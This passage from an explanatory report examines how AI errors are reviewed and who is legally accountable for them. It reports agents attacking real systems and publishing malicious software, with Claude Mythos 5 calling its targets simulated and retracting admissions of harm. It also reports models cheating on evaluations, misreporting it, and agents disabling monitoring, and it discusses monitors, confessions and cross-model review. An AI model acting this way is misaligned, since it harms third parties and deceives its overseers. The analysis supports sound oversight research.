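A related effect appears when models correct mistakes instead of rating them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and checked whether the model still reached the right result. A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its success rate falls when the error is in its own answer, so a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 40% of its own has a blind spot of 50%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models that do not reason at length before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

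Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to train these models to answer questions, which almost never show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Further training on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

A fresh conversation would help less than these percentages suggest, because Tsui planted the errors and many were easy to spot. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and missed on their own. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, which a new conversation can't supply.

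### Questioning Claude Mythos 5

Laboratory tests use small, artificial actions, but Anthropic studied a real one when it investigated how Claude Mythos 5 came to attack real systems. That investigation changed Anthropic's verdict on the July incidents. Researchers cut off the transcript at many points, inserted a question and recorded the model's replies.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the results of its commands one at a time, judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. In its original chain of thought, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that judgment in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had described 72% of the results as part of a simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

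This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether each result looked real and nobody had asked the original. Anthropic's internal research model allows a fairer comparison, because before its own attack it debated at length whether the internet it had reached was real, so it and its fresh copy were considering the same question. The original counted 31% of the evidence as a sign that the internet was real and the fresh copy counted 66%, a smaller but still large gap.

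Mythos 5's answers also changed during the run. Just after it settled on its plan to publish malicious software, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of its answers. About 200 actions later, the figure was about 15%, and by the time it published the software, it was close to zero. Over the same period, the evidence that the internet was real became stronger. This fits Khullar and colleagues' findings, since the model had taken more actions of its own each time Anthropic asked.

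When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic suggests that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people. Alternatively, the model may have taken the promise of privacy as a hint about the answer the questioner wanted.

When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm, often about 10%, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one case, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

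When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to attack the company it had found, the model said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that the permission did not. An investigator who had stopped after the first question would have concluded that the model had made a sincere mistake.

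Anthropic gives several reasons for caution:

- **Wording.** The model often answered a general question, such as what was going on, differently from a pointed one about whether it was connected to the real internet.
- **Sample.** The results for Mythos 5 come from a single run. Repeated answers from the same point in a transcript tend to agree, so collecting more of them adds little precision.
- **AI graders.** Other AI models classified most of the answers, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

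By that standard, the rise from 13% to 27% is stronger evidence than either figure alone, and the 56% figure is weaker because there is nothing to compare it with.

Anthropic then asked nine models about the transcripts as if each model had produced them. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 admitted almost every time that the reasoning was biased, while Mythos 5 did so in about 23% of its answers about its own transcript. Anthropic found the newer models' answers reassuring, but those models were judging another model's actions, and Khullar and colleagues found little bias when models did that. Anthropic acknowledges that the newer models might answer differently about their own actions.

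### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. It differs from self-attribution bias, which is a change in the verdict on the same text. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this ability to a preference for it. Later work cited by Khullar and colleagues attributes the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. Starting a new conversation would not remove the preference, since the same text would be just as predictable to a fresh copy of the model.

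Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that picks its own summary over a weaker model's may be picking the better summary. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) criticises earlier tests on this point.

Recent results are mixed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an AI agent that maintains technical documentation. A panel of three models from other developers judged the agent's work, as did a fourth model from the same developer as the agent's model. In 192 comparisons of usefulness, the fourth judge sided with the agent against the panel 4 times, while the panel sided with the agent against the fourth judge 48 times. The fourth judge also marked 164 of the agent's statements as incorrect, while the panel marked 57. But in a comparison of 35 answers before and after the agent's repairs, the fourth judge preferred the repaired version more often than the panel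 did.

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, found that a model judged its own work too harshly. A small Google model solved 52 of 100 competition mathematics problems. A second copy of the model, or a model from another family, then reviewed each solution, and the first copy could revise any that the reviewer rejected.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final number correct |
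| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | 52 |
| Same model | 85% | 35% | 58 |
| Another developer's model | 56% | 2% | 64 |
| A much weaker model | 4% | 0% | 52 |

The same-model reviewer caught the most errors, but it raised so many false alarms that its verdicts were unreliable. It did little damage only because the first copy of the model usually ignored it. In three cases, that copy replaced a right answer with a wrong one after a false alarm.

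Only the gain from 52 to 64 was statistically significant, and the difference between 58 and 64 could easily be due to chance. Tanveer also counted unreadable reviews as approvals. Because 16% of the reviews from the other developer's model were unreadable, that model may be more prone to false alarms than it appears. Still, the result shows that models don't always judge their own work leniently.

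### Training models to confess

Models without special training often fail to report what they did wrong. The British government's AI Security Institute gave five leading models 475 tests each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. When the institute asked the models about it, they both said what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

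Developers have tried to change this through training. In 2025 Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) says that the reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task. If admitting a shortcut lowered the reward, a model would learn to leave it out. The trained models' confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

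Another group trained models to admit factual mistakes in simple questions and answers. Those models also became more likely to admit to hidden goals that researchers had given them, though the training had never mentioned such goals. *Split Personality Training* proposes a variant in which a detachable part of the model writes the honest report. The developer switches this part off during ordinary work, so training it can't make the model worse at its main job.

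A confession is only useful if the model has some information about its own errors to report. The evidence on this is mixed:

- **Unused information.** *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a program that read a model's internal activity separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. The model therefore contained signs of its errors that its own verdict did not fully use.
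- **Some self-knowledge.** *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer predicted its later behaviour better than an explanation by another developer's model that had given the same answer.
- **Flattering forecasts.** In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted less harmful behaviour when a question was about them than when it was about an AI agent in general. The general question predicted their actual behaviour at least as well.

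Models also confess to things they have not done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B about four faults that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. It confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in 2.5% or fewer. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that confession rates varied greatly with the fault and the question. One model with no planted fault still made a specific, alarming confession, and the question largely determined its details.

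When faults are rare, even a modest rate of false confessions can make most confessions false. Suppose an agency has 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which contain a real fault, and its agent confesses to 45 of those. If the agent also confesses falsely in 20% of the other 950, the agency receives 190 false confessions, and only about one confession in five is true. If that rate were 2.5%, the agency would receive about 24 false confessions, and nearly two in three confessions would be true. In either case, someone would have to check each confession against the record of what the agent did.

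### Comparing the possible reviewers

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in the original conversation with reviews by a fresh copy of the model that saw only the finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 texts in Korean, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. Reviews were scored on F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were planted errors. The fresh copy scored 28.6% and the review in the original conversation 27.1%, a difference that could be chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh copy, because it mostly added false alarms.

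Song first reported that the fresh copy clearly outperformed a single review, but withdrew the claim after excluding one set of records that might not have been genuine model output. The small difference that remained doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues. The model had inserted the errors in Song's test in separate sessions, so the reviewer in the original conversation was not judging mistakes it had just made. The test may have hidden the bias in the same way as other prewritten tests.

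In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song added reviewers from other developers. One review by a fresh copy and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by fresh copies. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different one. GPT-5.4 scored much higher than the fresh copy on tutorials but slightly lower on code. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

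Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors overlap more when both models are accurate or come from the same developer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

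Agreement among several models is still informative in some subjects. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, but they were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. A reviewer who looked only for disagreement would have passed all six answers. On four of these questions, all the models had relied on the same convention or rule of thumb.

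*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged mostly different paragraphs. This suggests that a person adds more to an AI review than a second AI would, though it doesn't show which reviewers were right. A person who trusts the system or sees only its summary may lose this advantage through automation bias.

| Reviewer | Errors it tends to share with the system | What it can add |
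| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, same conversation | Gaps in knowledge, its earlier reading of the evidence, and leniency towards its own actions | A quick first check and leads for others to follow |
| Fresh copy, shown only the evidence and the result | Gaps in knowledge and a taste for familiar text | A reading free of the earlier reasoning |
| Fresh copy, shown the whole transcript | The same gaps, plus any bad argument in the transcript that persuades it | A view of how the mistake arose |
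| Another developer's model | Conventions common to many models | Some errors peculiar to the first model |
| Human | False records that both rely on, and the system's conclusion if it comes first | Different errors noticed, and enquiries outside the file |

The information a reviewer sees can matter as much as the choice of reviewer. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim of a simulation ran on a different Claude model. It flagged far more of the actions when Anthropic showed it only Mythos 5's actions and their results, without its reasoning. But the reasoning sometimes reveals a harm that the actions alone do not, so a reviewer could judge the actions first and then read the reasoning.

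Suppose an agent had stopped Joan Pryce's benefit after deciding that she and Janet were the same person. If the agency asked the agent in the same conversation whether the match was sound, the conversation would already contain its earlier conclusion. A fresh copy given only the two records might detect that Joan and Janet lived in different cities. It would probably miss this if its training had led it to treat a shared surname and birthday as proof, and another developer's model might have learned the same shortcut.

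If the tax office's record gave neither an address nor a full first name, no reviewer could find the mistake by rereading the file. Someone would have to call the employer. The agency could let an AI reviewer make that enquiry, but it would first need a rule that no person or AI could confirm the match without evidence from outside the file.

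## What laws and courts say about who must answer and who must investigate

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then at least let the person ask a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

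An organisation could try to avoid these duties by splitting the decision between two companies. One would calculate a score and call it information, and the other would rely on that score to make the formal decision.

### When a score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its clients made the decisions. A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score could itself be an automated decision.

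In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The loan applicant, OQ, could not then demand an explanation from the credit agency, SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

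If Joan Pryce lived in an EU country, she could argue that the program's match was the decision in her case, even though an officer confirmed it. A court would have to extend the ruling slightly, because her agency both ran the program and employed the officer. It would also have to decide what counts as drawing strongly on a result, since the CJEU set no percentage. An officer who confirms 59 of 60 recommendations may be deferring to the program, or the program may usually be right. A court would learn more by asking whether the officer had the time, information and authority to disagree.

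### What an explanation must contain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this ruling was unsure what Dun & Bradstreet should hand over, so it too asked the CJEU.

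According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. For example, the agency could tell Joan that it counted wages from an employer in another city because the surname, initial and date of birth matched hers, and that it would have kept paying her if it had not counted them.

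If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. In the Horizon cases, by contrast, the Post Office and Fujitsu largely controlled what the accused subpostmasters could learn about the software.

### Blaming the chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied on time. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel, and it pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule.

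In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He reasoned that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

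The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Rivers also never learned why the chatbot was wrong, because Air Canada provided no information about how it worked, but he could decide the case without knowing. A forum can compensate one person cheaply if the deployer's duty doesn't depend on the technical cause, but the fault may remain and affect the next customer.

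### Blaming the employer

Derek Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected for all of them, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. The remaining claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. Lin relied on the allegation that the software went beyond applying the employers' criteria by rote and took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

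*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) defends the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use it. One objection is that an agent normally acts under the control of whoever appointed it, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can override a result, switch off a feature or end the contract. Under this theory, both Workday and the employers may be liable.

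Workday denies the claims. A spokesperson said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". In June 2026 Lin rejected most of the company's attempt to dismiss the latest version of the lawsuit. She held that Workday could be liable under California law even for screening people outside the state, because it had allegedly acted from its California headquarters, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*.

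The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide group for the age claims, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and reject proposed classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday described itself in the filing as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

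Workday's argument against group claims is partly persuasive. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, each customer configures the screening features itself, and a score that one employer ignores may decide the outcome at another. But someone suing alone would have to find out which employers used which features and then pay experts to examine them. If Lin accepts the argument, Workday will avoid most of the applicants' claims because so many organisations are involved, without anyone having shown that it did nothing wrong.

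### Autonomy as a defence

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Mills, a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 similarly bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Under the California law, a defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was partly to blame. The manufacturer in Matthias's example of the responsibility gap could not argue in a Californian court that its lift had acted by itself, but it could argue that it had no way to predict the half-hour wait.

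In the EU, foreseeability will often matter less under the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it goes on sale. The manufacturer can still escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

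The directive also lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. In the Horizon cases, English criminal courts instead presumed that the computer was working.

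The new directive would help someone injured by a self-driving car much more than it would help Joan. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses such as a missed benefit payment. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a separate law to make fault easier to prove in other AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Who reports and who investigates first

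Liability rules let an injured person sue, but they must first discover that something went wrong. Incident-reporting laws require the developer to tell the authorities. The table compares two duties in the EU's AI Act with one in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models |
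| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | A serious incident, which under a voluntary code includes a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model's deception of its developer that materially raises such a risk |
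| Deadline | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| First investigation | The developer | The developer | None required; the developer describes what happened |
| What the authority may demand | Documents, data and, if those are not enough, source code | Information, and access to the model to evaluate it | Nothing under the reporting duty itself |
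| When it applies | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |

Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules. Until those rules apply, Article 73 covers almost no systems.

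Under Article 73, the developer must report a serious incident once it finds that its system caused it or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than the deadline in the table. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the developer and the authorities. The developer then investigates, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects some of the evidence that outside investigators would need.

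Even once it applies, Article 73 will miss many of the harms that automated decisions cause. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's averaging or Joan's matching program. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit. Article 73 will also miss incidents that the developer never hears about and so can't report.

SB 53 has a much higher threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face injured nobody. It would probably have required a report only if the agents' deception of OpenAI had materially raised such a risk, which lawyers could dispute at length. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state's emergency office must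 publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, using older and broader laws. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also claims that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

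Foreseeability will be central to California's case against OpenAI. OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Attorney General Rob Bonta's office replies that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment, knowing the models were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the attack was foreseeable, it doesn't matter much that nobody told the agents to carry it out.

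OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report and stronger safeguards, and to the independent report, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's agents also broke into real organisations during tests. Other developers' failures would not excuse OpenAI's, but they are relevant to whether its precautions were unusually poor.

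Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these were confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also uses OpenAI's published findings about agents that disabled monitoring. Using companies' disclosures against them could make them less candid, which is the usual worry about using accident reports in damages suits. But IBTimes UK reports that Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, and the state can keep using such powers if companies stop disclosing voluntarily.

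The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for the company. They would be far larger if the court counted every misled user. The court has not yet ruled on any of the claims.

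### The European Commission and the research exemption

The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents after the summer's incidents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

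On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Neither company immediately commented. A fine could reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

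The companies' strongest defence may be that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development of a model before the model goes on the market. The lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The wording of the Act partly supports each side. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "development" as well as from sale or use. That requirement would have little effect if everything before a sale were exempt. But the exemption still covers dangerous research, unless it involves testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The developers had meant to isolate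 these tests from the outside world, so a court might find that the definition doesn't fit. The outcome would also depend on whether each model was already on sale when its agents broke into the systems.

If the lawyers are right, the Act's duties would be weakest when a model is new and its developer knows least about what it will do. Victims could still sue under ordinary national law, but only after noticing the break-in, and some of Anthropic's victims had not noticed it.

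### What enforcement there has been

Only an enforcement record shows whether a forum uses the powers a statute gives it. For the AI Act's rules on powerful models, that record consists of requests for information. KultureGeek reports that the European Commission had not penalised either company by early December 2026, four months after it gained the power to do so. Australia accepted the Royal Commission's proposals on automated decisions but has not brought them into force.

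The older rules have produced results slowly. OQ complained to her data protection regulator in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's answer. The Austrian customer won a final ruling but needed another case to establish what that ruling entitled them to. Moffatt recovered a few hundred dollars about 15 months after buying the tickets. Mobley has been suing for almost four years without a trial.

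American job applicants depend heavily on private lawsuits because the federal government now does less to enforce discrimination law. Chang reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and that the president ordered agencies in April to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Congress did not change the discrimination laws, so the legal duties stayed the same.

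A low number of penalties can mean that companies obey a law or that nobody is checking. New York City requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The city agency in charge received two complaints in the first two years, and it found one breach when it reviewed 32 companies. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the agency's work, in which auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.
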